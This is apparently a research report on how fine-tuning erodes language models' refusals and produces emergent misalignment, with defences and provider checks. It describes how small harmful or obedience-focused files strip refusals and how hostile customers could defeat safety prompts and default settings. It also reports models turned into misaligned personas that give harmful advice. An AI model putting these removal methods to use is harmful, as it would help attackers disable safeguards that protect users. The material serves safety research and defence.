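A model can refuse less often without giving more harmful answers, so the team also had Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judge the answers. It rated 0–9% of the original models' answers as unsafe, and 84–98% after training on 100 harmful examples. The clearest figures for fewer harmful examples come from Llama 3.1, trained on files of 100 examples that were mostly benign. Its unsafe rate rose from 4–5% to 78–94% with five harmful examples in the file, 82–98% with 15 and 98–100% with 35. Most of the increase came with the first five, although the benign examples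 may have contributed.

### Freezing the layers that matter

To find the part worth protecting, Lee and colleagues ran each tuned model alongside its original and copied the original's internal state into the tuned model, one layer at a time. Copying an early layer did nothing. Copying a layer at a certain depth restored refusals almost completely, even though the later layers still had their altered weights. The harmful training had evidently not erased everything the model needed to refuse.

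The team then froze every layer up to that depth (18 of 32 layers in Llama 3.1), so that training could not change them, and repeated the harmful training. With 100 examples, freezing made almost no difference, and refusal rates ended between 0% and 3% on all six models. Training had removed refusals by changing the remaining layers instead. In Llama, the depth at which copying restored refusals moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28.

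Freezing looks more effective when Llama Guard rates the answers than when refusal phrases are counted. By Llama Guard's ratings, it lowered the unsafe rate on every model, from 89–95% to 23–63% on OLMo 2 13B but only from 94–98% to 89–92% on Llama. Counting refusal phrases overstates the damage because it misses some answers in which the tuned models merely repeated the request and remarked that it was illegal or unkind, without using a standard refusal phrase.

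Freezing layers worked much better when there were few harmful examples. After five, Llama refused 91–96% of requests with the layers frozen and at most 5% without. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the model gave a refusal rate of only 16–24%, so the choice of layers mattered. Llama's protection still held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25. At 25 examples, OLMo 2 7B kept nearly all its refusals, Tulu and Qwen kept some, and the results for the other two models were inconclusive.

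In the mostly benign files, freezing kept Llama's refusal rate at 74–92% when five of the 100 examples were harmful, and the model still learnt its task. With 15 harmful examples, the rate fell to 8–14%. Freezing is therefore a plausible safeguard for a company with a few bad lines in its data, but it won't stop a customer who can add more. The team also tried repairing models after training, but this failed too against an attacker who knew about the repair.

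### Uncovering old abilities or teaching new ones

A fine-tuned model may give harmful answers because fine-tuning uncovered abilities it already had, or because fine-tuning taught it new ones. The distinction matters to a provider because uncovering existing abilities takes very little data, but what the model learnt earlier limits the harm this can do.

The evidence strongly suggests that fine-tuning on a small training file uncovers abilities the model already has. The base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, which had not been fine-tuned, complied with most harmful requests. Five examples also can't contain the information needed to answer varied requests from a different dataset, so most of it must come from pre-training. *TuCo* (2025) summarises earlier experiments on artificial tasks in which fine-tuning formed a thin "wrapper" around existing abilities, and further training easily removed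 that wrapper. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on the inner workings of models, draws the same inference about refusal training.

Pruning, which removes selected weights, provides a more direct test. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) compared pruned and unpruned models after training on Dolly, one of the benign datasets from the 2023 tests. The pruned version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 88% lower for harmfulness than the unpruned one. Pruning beforehand should have made less difference if benign training had taught the model to produce harmful answers.

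*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of why fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals before its underlying abilities. It treats a model as a compressor of all its training data. If the pre-training data is $k$ times as large as the refusal data, a small amount of new data worsens the model's fit to the refusal data roughly $k$ times as fast as its fit to the pre-training data. With $k$ in the thousands, the model would lose its refusals long before its general knowledge. However, the proof assumes that the model learns from all the data together, whereas a fine-tuning service trains on the customer's file last.

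Teaching new knowledge takes far more data. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on entries from a catalogue of gene functions and tested it on 379 entries they had left out. After 20 passes through the training data, 22 of its wrong answers had become right, mostly where the model already had some trace of the fact. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) kept medical text out of a small model's pre-training and suppressed the medical knowledge that remained. To predict medical papers as well as an ordinary model, it then needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as a model given only the filtering. By contrast, they note that further training quickly reverses attempts to remove knowledge after pre-training.

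A few examples can still teach a model something small. FAR AI used 35 examples to make GPT-4 put a web address it hadn't seen before into its code. A determined customer could also teach a model a specialised subject, but that would take a large file, whereas ten examples were enough to remove refusals.

### What may not hold for large hosted models

The basic result also holds for hosted models, since fine-tuning on small files removed refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in 2023. The number of examples needed is probably different, because it varied even among six open-weight models of similar size. Some lost their refusals after five examples, and others needed 25. A hosted service may also screen the file and choose different training settings, whereas Lee and colleagues controlled the whole process. They tested no more than 100 examples, and all their harmful data came from one collection.

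The results about particular layers are even less likely to carry over to other models. The right depth differed from model to model, and when the team left only the last layer trainable, OLMo 2 13B kept at least 90% of its refusals, but four of the other models lost nearly all of theirs. A provider would have to repeat the measurements on its own model, and outsiders can't do that without the weights. The same applies to the shallow-refusal measurements, which require a base version of the model for comparison. A large hosted model with different refusal training might not show the same pattern.

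It is also unclear whether larger models are safer. Ji and colleagues report that models revert to pre-training behaviour more readily as the model and its pre-training data grow, which would make large hosted models more vulnerable. Pruning reduced harm after benign training by 88% on an 8-billion-parameter model but by only 32% on a 32-billion-parameter one. The two models come from different families, so size may not explain the gap, but it is a reason to doubt that a protection tested on a small model will work as well on a large one.

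## GPT-4o trained on insecure code

In the 2023 tests, models trained on compliant answers to harmful requests went on to comply with other harmful requests, roughly as a reader of the training files would expect. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports the stranger finding that GPT-4o, after being trained to write code with security flaws, also praised Nazi ideology and gave violent advice in conversations unrelated to code. The team called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow task makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated ones. They first described it in a preprint in February 2025, and Nature published the fuller study in January 2026.

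### The experiment

The training file contained 6,000 programming requests, each answered only with code that had a security vulnerability. The requests didn't mention security, and the answers didn't warn about the vulnerabilities. After training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks, which was the intended result.

Betley and colleagues then asked the tuned model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A GPT-4o judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values and for coherence. The team discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for values. By that rule, the tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did.

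This 20% measures harmful answers to innocent questions, whereas the harmfulness rates of 2023 measured answers to harmful requests.

Stronger models gave misaligned answers more often. After the same training, GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, gave them about 50% of the time, while GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave very few. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model from Alibaba, also gave them, but less than 10% of the time.

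### The same code with a different request

Insecure code alone doesn't explain the result. Models trained on secure answers to similar requests did not become misaligned. Another set was trained on the same insecure code, but with requests that explicitly asked for vulnerabilities, for instance to use in teaching. These models also passed the eight questions.

In the original dataset, the assistant gives insecure code to users who have no reason to expect it, while in the educational version users ask for insecure code. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the apparent intention behind an answer matters more than its content.

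*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) weakens this control somewhat. It reports that GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching version gave misaligned answers when the test prompts contained cues from the training requests. A legitimate purpose seems to limit the effect to certain contexts without removing it.

### Harmful views, but refusals intact

The team also compared the insecure-code models with models trained to comply with harmful requests. The latter did comply with such requests, but didn't show the same broad misalignment on innocent questions. The insecure-code models typically still refused explicit harmful requests, yet volunteered harmful views and advice when asked innocent questions.

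In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found the same split in a smaller Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. The model gave harmful answers to innocent questions but showed no strong sign of misalignment on a standard benchmark of harmful requests.

As with FAR AI's coding assistant, the likely victim is an ordinary user, and a post-training evaluation that uses only harmful requests could miss the problem.

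### Misaligned personas

OpenAI's researchers reproduced the effect within months. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) also reports it after training on incorrect advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on correct answers did not produce it. Subtly wrong answers, which are harder to spot by eye, caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong ones.

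To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate patterns called features. Their autoencoder had 2.1 million features. They compared the activity of these features before and after the harmful training and selected the 1,000 whose activity had increased most. They then tested what each one did by adding it to the model's activity or subtracting it.

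Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which the team named the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on lines spoken by morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the tuned models suppressed them. The same few features worked across models trained on different subjects, which is more informative than the existence of an effect, since the researchers chose the features for their effect on misalignment.

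Wang and colleagues explain this through the training loss. Pre-training text contains many kinds of speaker, some of them malicious or sarcastic. Strengthening a malicious persona during fine-tuning makes the bad answers in the training file more probable, which lowers the loss. But the persona also has other habits, which appear when the model is asked about other subjects.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

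*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a rival account, in which narrow fine-tuning "erodes" the safety alignment a model already had. One piece of evidence for this account is Schreiber and Goldstein's finding, in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), that models with better initial alignment lost more of it. They concede, though, that those models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

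The erosion account does not easily explain misalignment in models that had little safety training to erode. Wang and colleagues repeated their training on a version of GPT-4o that had never had refusal training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Betley and colleagues also produced the effect in a base version of Qwen, which had only been pre-trained. The persona account fits these cases better, though both processes could occur in a commercial model.

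If the personas come from pre-training, changing the pre-training text might help. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested this with four models whose pre-training text differed in its discussion of AI. All four became misaligned after the harmful fine-tuning, and none did consistently better than the others.

### Repairs that pass the test

Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After only 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment had fallen to 0.1%. Training it instead on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with programming, lowered misalignment to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

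Rao and colleagues also saw a very fast recovery in their Qwen model, but the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. Once they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. They didn't test GPT-4o, so OpenAI's result may still hold, but it needs the same check.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then, to repair them, on up to 10,000 examples of good chat behaviour. The repaired models could pass the usual test questions and still give misaligned answers when a prompt shared features with the coding data.

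Diluting the insecure code with ordinary chat had a similar result. When the file was 20% insecure code and 80% chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the usual questions, but 22.3% of the time when the instructions resembled a coding task. GPT-4.1 gave them less than 2.1% of the time on the usual questions and 31.2% of the time with the coding-style instructions, so a provider that tested only the usual questions would have judged both models safe.

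During training, *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalises changes to the internal features linked to misalignment. This suppressed the misalignment at first, but it could return with longer training, partly through other directions in the same layer.

Stopping training early is simpler, but the evidence on whether it works conflicts. Betley and colleagues doubted that it would help, because Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct was still improving at its coding task after misalignment had begun. Schreiber and Goldstein disagree. They studied seven training runs that produced misalignment and found the last checkpoint in each at which the model was not significantly worse than one trained on secure code. By then the models had learnt 93% of the task on average. However, a difference that is not significant could still be a small but real harm. The method also failed on reckless medical advice, where no model could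 retain 90% of the task and avoid misalignment on their main test.

Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't inspect GPT-4o's intermediate checkpoints, so they cut the learning rate to 3% of the default instead. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. The result is useful to careful customers, but it doesn't protect against hostile ones, who would leave the learning rate at its default.

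### How consistent is the effect?

Critics make a good case that the headline figure of 20% is too high. It comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected because they brought out interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The rate also depends on the answer format. In the Nature study, asking for answers in a code format raised it, even in models that had looked fine on the plain questions.

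In their own replication, Schreiber and Goldstein had models complete 240 unfinished sentences, and compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Of 12 open-weight models, three became misaligned in one of their two training runs, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did in both. These two were among the largest models, with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters.

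Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and found no clear relation to model size. This conflicts with Schreiber and Goldstein less than it seems to, because the largest model tested had 70 billion parameters and the earlier pattern came mainly from models above 200 billion.

The scores in this benchmark run from 0, for no change, to 1, for the worst possible behaviour, averaged over eight kinds of misconduct such as deception and discrimination. These are the averages for four of the models across all the datasets:

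| Model | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

The low scores of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the two newest of the eight models, don't yet show that developers have fixed the problem. Gemma 4 had a low average but a shift of 0.425 in deception. Qwen3.8 has an unusual architecture, and the LoRA training left an important part of most of its layers untouched, so the training may have affected it less. Ministral scored high but also lost general ability, so some of its score may reflect incompetence. None of these 2026 studies tuned a hosted OpenAI model newer than GPT-4.1, so it is unknown how OpenAI's current hosted models would respond.

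Insecure code is also one of the weaker triggers. Averaged over the eight models, it scored 0.00 on the original eight questions, but the longer benchmark found a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, reckless medical advice made all 12 models significantly misaligned, although some of the test sentences were about safety and harm, so the training related more directly to those sentences.

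The objection is right that no single rate describes emergent misalignment, and that 20% is a poor estimate of how often a tuned model will misbehave in ordinary use. Betley and colleagues say their questions may not predict practical harm. But the effect isn't limited to a few odd prompts, since it has appeared with other questions, other judges and many other datasets. Its unevenness is also partly predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict how well a tuned model would score on particular questions from the model's internal activity on those questions before the narrow training.

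The inconsistency between models is part of the problem for a provider, because the same file can be nearly harmless to one model and damaging to another, and the provider cannot tell from the file's text which effect it will have.

### What data screening cannot predict

A screen that sorts text into categories such as hate, violence and sexual content would flag little in 6,000 pieces of working code. A provider could feasibly add a check for security flaws, since Betley and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify code this way. But the check would find the same flaws in the teaching version of the dataset, which had a far weaker effect on the model.

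Other subjects would need their own checks. Subtly wrong medical or legal advice is much harder to detect than abuse, because the screen has to determine the right answer. Some datasets contain hardly anything to check. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 14,927 number sequences from a model instructed to be evil, leaving the instruction out of the file. Some of the numbers, such as 666, had unpleasant associations. The tuned models gave misaligned answers, mostly when the questions had the same format as the training data.

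Both research groups drew the consequence for fine-tuning services: a customer's data need not display the harm that the provider is trying to catch.

Customers who do this by accident are probably at less risk. On OpenAI's standard test, GPT-4o became mildly misaligned only when 75% of the code was insecure, or when 25% of the health advice was wrong, and few companies have data that bad. Nearly all the evidence also comes from text written by language models. When Wang and colleagues used human-written data, they found broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with. Smaller amounts of bad data may still have an effect, because Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on data with only 5% insecure code gave misaligned answers in coding contexts.

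Providers might be able to notice this by measuring the toxic persona feature. In GPT-4o, its activity rose when just 5% of the training data was bad, while the score on the behavioural test was still zero. A provider has the access to measure such features in every tuned model. However, Wang and colleagues had already seen the misbehaviour they were looking for, and they leave open whether the method would find a kind nobody had thought to test for.

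## Training settings and prompt templates

How far fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals depends on the training file, but also on the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and prompt template, which is the fixed wording placed around each request to the tuned model. A provider or a careful customer could probably prevent much of the accidental weakening caused by benign data by choosing these settings better, though most of the evidence comes from small open-weight models.

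### Counting gradient steps

The number of gradient steps in a job is

$$\text{steps} = \frac{\text{epochs} \times \text{examples}}{\text{batch size}}$$

The number of training steps is the number of examples divided by the batch size, multiplied by the number of epochs. Ten examples at a batch size of 1 make 50 steps over five epochs, and a thousand examples at a batch size of 4 make 750 steps over three. OpenAI's service seems to count steps the same way. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained GPT-4o-mini on 14,624 examples at a batch size of 32, which makes 457 steps per epoch. OpenAI's log for the job lists checkpoints at steps 1,371 and 1,828, exactly three and four epochs in.

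The 750-step job needn't do more damage than the 50-step job, because damage also depends on the size and direction of each step. Suppose every gradient has a length of 1. If all 50 steps of the short job point the same way, the weights move $50\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the 750 steps of the long job point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and the weights typically end up about $\sqrt{750}\,\eta$, or $27\eta$, from where they started. The short job has then moved the model almost twice as far. Real jobs fall between these extremes, but ten examples that all teach compliance probably move the weights in a more consistent direction than a thousand varied ones.

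The content of the training examples also matters. In the 2023 tests by Qi and colleagues, Llama 2's harmfulness rate reached 50.0% after five steps on harmful data, but only 12.1% after about 114 steps on the benign Dolly dataset. The harmful run's learning rate was 2.5 times as high, which is far too little to offset the difference in steps.

### Learning rate and batch size

For their main benign tests on Llama 2, Qi and colleagues used the officially recommended learning rate of 0.00002 and batch size of 128. They then trained on Alpaca with a learning rate of 0.00005 and batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more harm, possibly because the updates were larger and less stable. But in a one-epoch run, a batch size of 16 takes eight times as many steps as a batch size of 128, so the test can't separate the effect of noisier steps from the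 effect of more steps.

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, went further and argued that poor settings, rather than an unavoidable trade-off, often cause the damage. They varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches they combined into one step, which has much the same effect as a larger batch. When gentler settings slowed learning, they trained for more epochs. These are the harmfulness rates on AdvBench after training on benign data:

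| Model and training data | Ordinary settings | Careful settings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Dolly | 15.96% | 4.62% |
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 18.46% | 8.08% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, Dolly | 63.46% | 13.27% |
| Phi-3 3B, Dolly | 49.04% | 18.27% |

For Llama 2 trained on Dolly, the number of harmful answers fell from 83 to 24 out of 520. The model lost little usefulness. Its MT-Bench score for general conversation rose from 4.46 to 4.89 for the version trained on Dolly and fell from 4.98 to 4.67 for the version trained on Alpaca.

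Careful settings helped less on WildJailbreak, a set of requests worded to get past refusals, where they lowered the Dolly-trained Llama's rate only from 57.50% to 48.85%. The model also answered fewer of the collection's harmless requests (74.76%, down from 80.48%), so some of the improvement may come from refusing more requests in general.

A bigger problem with the AdvBench figures is that the "ordinary" runs used batches of eight on each of two processors, far below the official 128. With the official settings, Qi and colleagues measured 5.2% on AdvBench after training Llama 2 on Alpaca, already lower than the 8.08% that Kim and colleagues got from careful settings. Yet that same model fully complied with 16.1% of the requests in Qi's own test, so a low rate on AdvBench is weak evidence that a model has kept its refusals.

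The scoring was again a crude search for stock phrases. The list included "illegal", so a harmful answer containing that word could be counted as safe. Careful settings also helped when GPT-4o judged the answers, which makes the direction of the result more believable than its size.

To test why settings might matter, Kim and colleagues also added random noise to Llama 2's weights. At a certain level of noise, the refusals had disappeared while general ability was declining only slowly. Refusals apparently survive within a narrower range of weights than ordinary skills do, so large or erratic training steps can destroy them while the model otherwise seems to work normally. Keeping a running average of the weights during training lowered the AdvBench rate further, to 2.70% after fine-tuning on Dolly and 3.08% after fine-tuning on Alpaca.

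### When the task conflicts with refusals

Other researchers doubt that settings can solve the problem. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, derive theoretical limits on how much safety a model can keep while it gains ability. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that during fine-tuning, the gradients for learning a task conflict with those for preserving refusals.

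A standard approximation shows how both views could be partly right. Let $L_s$ be the model's loss on a set of refusals, $g_s$ the gradient of that loss, and $g_t$ the gradient for the customer's task. One step on the task changes the refusal loss by about

$$\Delta L_s \approx -\eta \, g_s \cdot g_t + \frac{\eta^2}{2} \, g_t^{\top} H \, g_t$$

where $H$ describes how sharply the refusal loss curves. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, $g_s \cdot g_t$ is negative and the first term raises the refusal loss. Halving the learning rate halves this harm per step, but the model then needs about twice as many steps to learn the task, so the total hardly changes. The second term shrinks to a quarter per step, and its total halves.

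Gentler training settings can thus reduce the damage from steps that are too large, but they can't remove a conflict between learning the task and preserving refusals. Such a conflict would be consistent with the harmful answers that remained after careful training, since Llama 2 answered almost no AdvBench requests before fine-tuning. Nobody has measured how much of the damage in a hosted service comes from large steps and how much comes from this conflict.

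### A safety prompt after training but not during it

A prompt template is the fixed text that surrounds a user's request. It often includes a safety prompt, which is an instruction to be helpful but avoid harm. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that keeping the template the same in training and use can be the wrong choice for safety. This is the usual advice because a mismatch can make the model worse at its task.

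They trained Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on the GSM8K maths problems, with and without a safety prompt. They then tested each tuned model both ways on 400 direct harmful requests from four categories in which fine-tuned models tend to do badly. As in the tests by Qi and colleagues, an answer counted as harmful only if a GPT-4 judge gave it the top score. The Llama figures are averages over three training runs.

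| Safety prompt in training | Safety prompt in use | Llama 2 harmful answers | Llama 2 maths score | GPT-3.5 Turbo harmful answers | GPT-3.5 Turbo maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 11.00% | 33.39% | 22.75% | 72.71% |
| Yes | Yes | 18.08% | 33.51% | 27.00% | 73.09% |
| Yes | No | 6.83% | 31.59% | 36.25% | 70.96% |
| No | Yes | 1.08% | 30.00% | 4.50% | 72.40% |

Before fine-tuning, both models gave harmful answers less than 1% of the time with the safety prompt. Fine-tuning with the prompt in place removed most of its protection. Fine-tuning without the prompt and adding it afterwards preserved nearly all of the protection, but lowered maths scores by about three points for Llama 2 and less than one point for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

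Stopping training earlier didn't work as well as adding the safety prompt only after training. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 problems from a larger maths collection, and this approach led to fewer harmful answers at all three lengths, with similar maths scores.

Lyu and colleagues say they don't fully understand why this works. The model may learn to answer readily in the format it saw during training, and an unfamiliar safety prompt may take it out of that format. Dubiński and colleagues similarly found that misalignment sometimes appears only when a prompt shares features with the training data. Unfamiliarity can't be the whole reason, though, because training with one safety prompt and using a different one still did noticeable damage.

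The method is cheap and needs no access to the weights, so it suits a company that controls its own product. But it keeps the tuned model safe only while the safety prompt is present. The same Llama model gave harmful answers 1.08% of the time with the prompt and 11.00% of the time without it. If customers write the standing instructions, a hostile customer can leave the safety prompt out. A provider that tests a tuned model only with a safety prompt could also overestimate how safe the model is in use.

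These experiments also cast doubt on one of the more hopeful results from Kim and colleagues, who trained Llama 2 on 15,000 examples from Orca, another instruction collection, and found no harmful answers on AdvBench. That result suggested that some datasets do no damage. Using the related OpenOrca collection and no safety prompt, Lyu and colleagues found harmful answers to 2.12% of AdvBench requests but 36.25% of their own 400 requests. The settings differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but the choice of test could easily explain why Orca looked harmless.

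### How much near-identical runs differ

Two runs with the same data and settings can still differ because of their random seeds. The model's answers can also vary, depending on the temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks a less likely token.

Fraser and colleagues measured how much this randomness affects safety scores. They trained two small open-weight models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, separately on Dolly and on an equal-sized subset of Alpaca. They ran each combination with five seeds for five epochs and saved the model after every epoch, which gave 100 checkpoints. In a second experiment, they trained Llama on its own answers to the questions in the two datasets, which gave another 50. All the runs used LoRA, a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 0.00002.

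The test was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories. The score was the share of requests that received substantial help, as judged by a smaller language model. Every model trained on the original datasets became substantially more harmful.

The size of the increase varied partly by chance. In the most extreme case, Llama trained on Dolly for four epochs scored between 0.73 and 0.82 depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests between models that a customer would regard as the same. Repeating the test on a single model also changed the result, more for tuned models than for the originals. A higher temperature raised Llama's average score but had no clear effect on Mistral's.

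This makes it hard to compare two settings from one run each. A difference of a few percentage points could be luck, including the gap between 4.62% and 2.70% in Kim and colleagues' results. The fall from 63.46% to 13.27% in their Qwen model is much harder to attribute to chance, although their study used a different test, on which random variation may be larger or smaller.

Studies also disagree on how the number of epochs affects safety. Qi and colleagues found that longer training on Alpaca didn't necessarily do more harm. Lyu and colleagues saw harmful answers generally increase with training, and Fraser and colleagues saw them increase or stay high. The learning rate may explain some of this. Kim and colleagues report that with a high rate, the damage occurred early and more epochs then changed little, whereas with a lower rate, harmful answers fell from 15.56% to 8.56%.

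The extra 50 checkpoints help to separate the effects of the data from those of the training process. With identical settings, Llama was far less harmful after training on its own answers than after training on the original ones. After one epoch on its own answers to the Dolly questions, it was slightly safer than before training. This is probably because a model already gives its own answers a high probability, so the loss on them is low and the gradients are small. A learning rate that is harmless with familiar text may therefore make the model less safe when the text is unfamiliar.

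Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but their download links lead to the base versions. It is therefore unclear how much refusal training the models had before fine-tuning.

How often a model refuses is also separate from how harmful its answers are. When the tuned models answered requests for hate speech, a Google classifier rated Mistral's answers as more toxic on average than before training, with some extreme cases. Llama complied more often after training, but its answers were about as toxic as before.

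By contrast, GPT-4o-mini models tuned for five epochs on OpenAI's service were on average less harmful than the standard model, though the scores again varied widely between seeds. Some of their few harmful answers were more toxic than any from the standard model. The researchers suspect that OpenAI applied extra safeguards that they couldn't see, so the result doesn't show what the training alone would have done. Partway through, OpenAI flagged their account for political campaigning, and they dropped the ten requests that had probably caused the warning.

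### What the services choose automatically

Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job* lists the same automatic defaults as OpenAI. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends leaving the settings unchanged for a first job.

| Setting | OpenAI | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | Automatic; customer may change | Automatic by default | Adjusted to dataset size; customer may change |
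| Batch size | Automatic; customer may change | Automatic by default | Not among the listed settings |
| Learning-rate multiplier | Automatic; customer may change | Automatic by default | 1; customer may change |
| Adapter size (how many extra weights to train) | Not among the listed settings | Not among the listed settings | Customer may change |

An outsider who doesn't know the provider's underlying learning rate can't tell whether a multiplier of 2 produces a low or high rate, or compare it with the rates in the Llama experiments. Microsoft generates a random seed if the customer doesn't supply one, so repeating a job can produce a slightly different model.

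Little is public about the values the automatic settings produce. In the GSM8K job that Lyu and colleagues ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI picked a batch size of 4 and a learning rate multiplier of 2. *Learning Rate Multiplier Values*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, includes the record of another GPT-3.5 Turbo job with nine epochs, a batch size of 1 and a multiplier of 2, but doesn't make clear who chose them. Two old jobs are far too few to work out how the automatic settings choose values.

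No published test shows that the default training settings of OpenAI, Microsoft or Google are unsafe for benign data. Qi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo refused less often after fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly with a batch size and learning rate chosen by OpenAI. But they couldn't try other values, so the drop in refusals may have come from the data. Schreiber and Goldstein came closest to a direct comparison, finding that a learning rate at 3% of the default removed most of the misalignment in GPT-4o. But their training file contained insecure code, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary customer data.

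There is no good evidence that the defaults are safe either. Google Cloud bases its recommended values on benchmarks of output quality. If refusals disappear before general ability does, as they did in the noise experiment, a setting that damages safety could still score well on these benchmarks. Providers could check this by also measuring refusals when they choose their defaults, and may already do so without publishing the results.

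The rule for setting epochs in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo notebook would have given a ten-line file ten epochs. When Qi and colleagues trained that model on ten examples designed to make it obedient, its harmfulness rate was 7.3% after three epochs, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. These results suggest that providers should test their defaults on small files separately. They don't show that the notebook's rule was unsafe for honest customers, because the researchers built the file to weaken refusals.

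### Accidents and deliberate removal

For a company with harmless data, the evidence favours a low learning rate, a reasonably large batch and a safety prompt added only after training. These choices have few drawbacks, and a provider could make the first two the default. The company would still need to test the tuned model, because some damage remained even in runs with careful settings.

A customer who wants to remove refusals can undo a cautious default if the service lets customers change the settings. A provider could instead fix the settings or limit their range, which might stop some small attacks. When Kim and colleagues trained Llama 2 on the same ten obedience examples, its harmfulness rate on AdvBench was 0% with careful training settings and 45.77% with ordinary ones.

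That result is encouraging, but the researchers didn't test an attacker who adapts to the restriction, for example by supplying more data. A fine-tuning service is useful only if customers' examples can change the model's behaviour, and settings that allow a company to teach a new task may also allow an attacker to teach the model to comply with harmful requests. With openly harmful data, a few training steps can be enough, and in the 2023 tests, changing the number of epochs made little difference when training on 100 harmful examples. Cautious settings might increase the amount of data an attacker needs, but no study has shown that they would stop a determined attacker.

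## What OpenAI, Microsoft and Google check

Cautious training settings won't stop a customer who sets out to remove a model's refusals, so a fine-tuning service also needs checks that the customer can't switch off. OpenAI and Microsoft screen training files and test the tuned model before the customer may use it. Google describes neither check in its public documentation on tuning.

Providers may run checks that they don't document. OpenAI doesn't mention screening training files in its current guide to supervised fine-tuning, but it has told customers in error messages that its moderation system blocked their files. Google could also be running checks that it doesn't describe publicly.

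| | OpenAI | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data screening | Not in the current guide, but customers report blocked files | Yes, for four kinds of harm | Not mentioned |
| Post-training evaluation | Yes, in 13 categories | Yes, with simulated conversations | Not mentioned as a safety check; customers can add an evaluation of their own |
| Pass thresholds | Set by OpenAI, unpublished | Set by Microsoft, customers can't change them | Not mentioned |
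| Filters on the model in use | Classifiers on requests to GPT-5; tuned models not mentioned | On by default for all but audio models; customers can configure them | Two fixed filters; customers set the thresholds of the others |
| Record of the safety test | Results by category, visible to the customer | Final verdict only | Not mentioned |

### Screening the training file

Microsoft describes its screen in the most detail. When it launched fine-tuning for GPT-4, it announced one check before training and another after, saying it wanted to keep bad actors from adapting powerful models for malicious ends. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* says the screen runs automatically and looks for four kinds of harm: violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and unfairness. Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails the screen.

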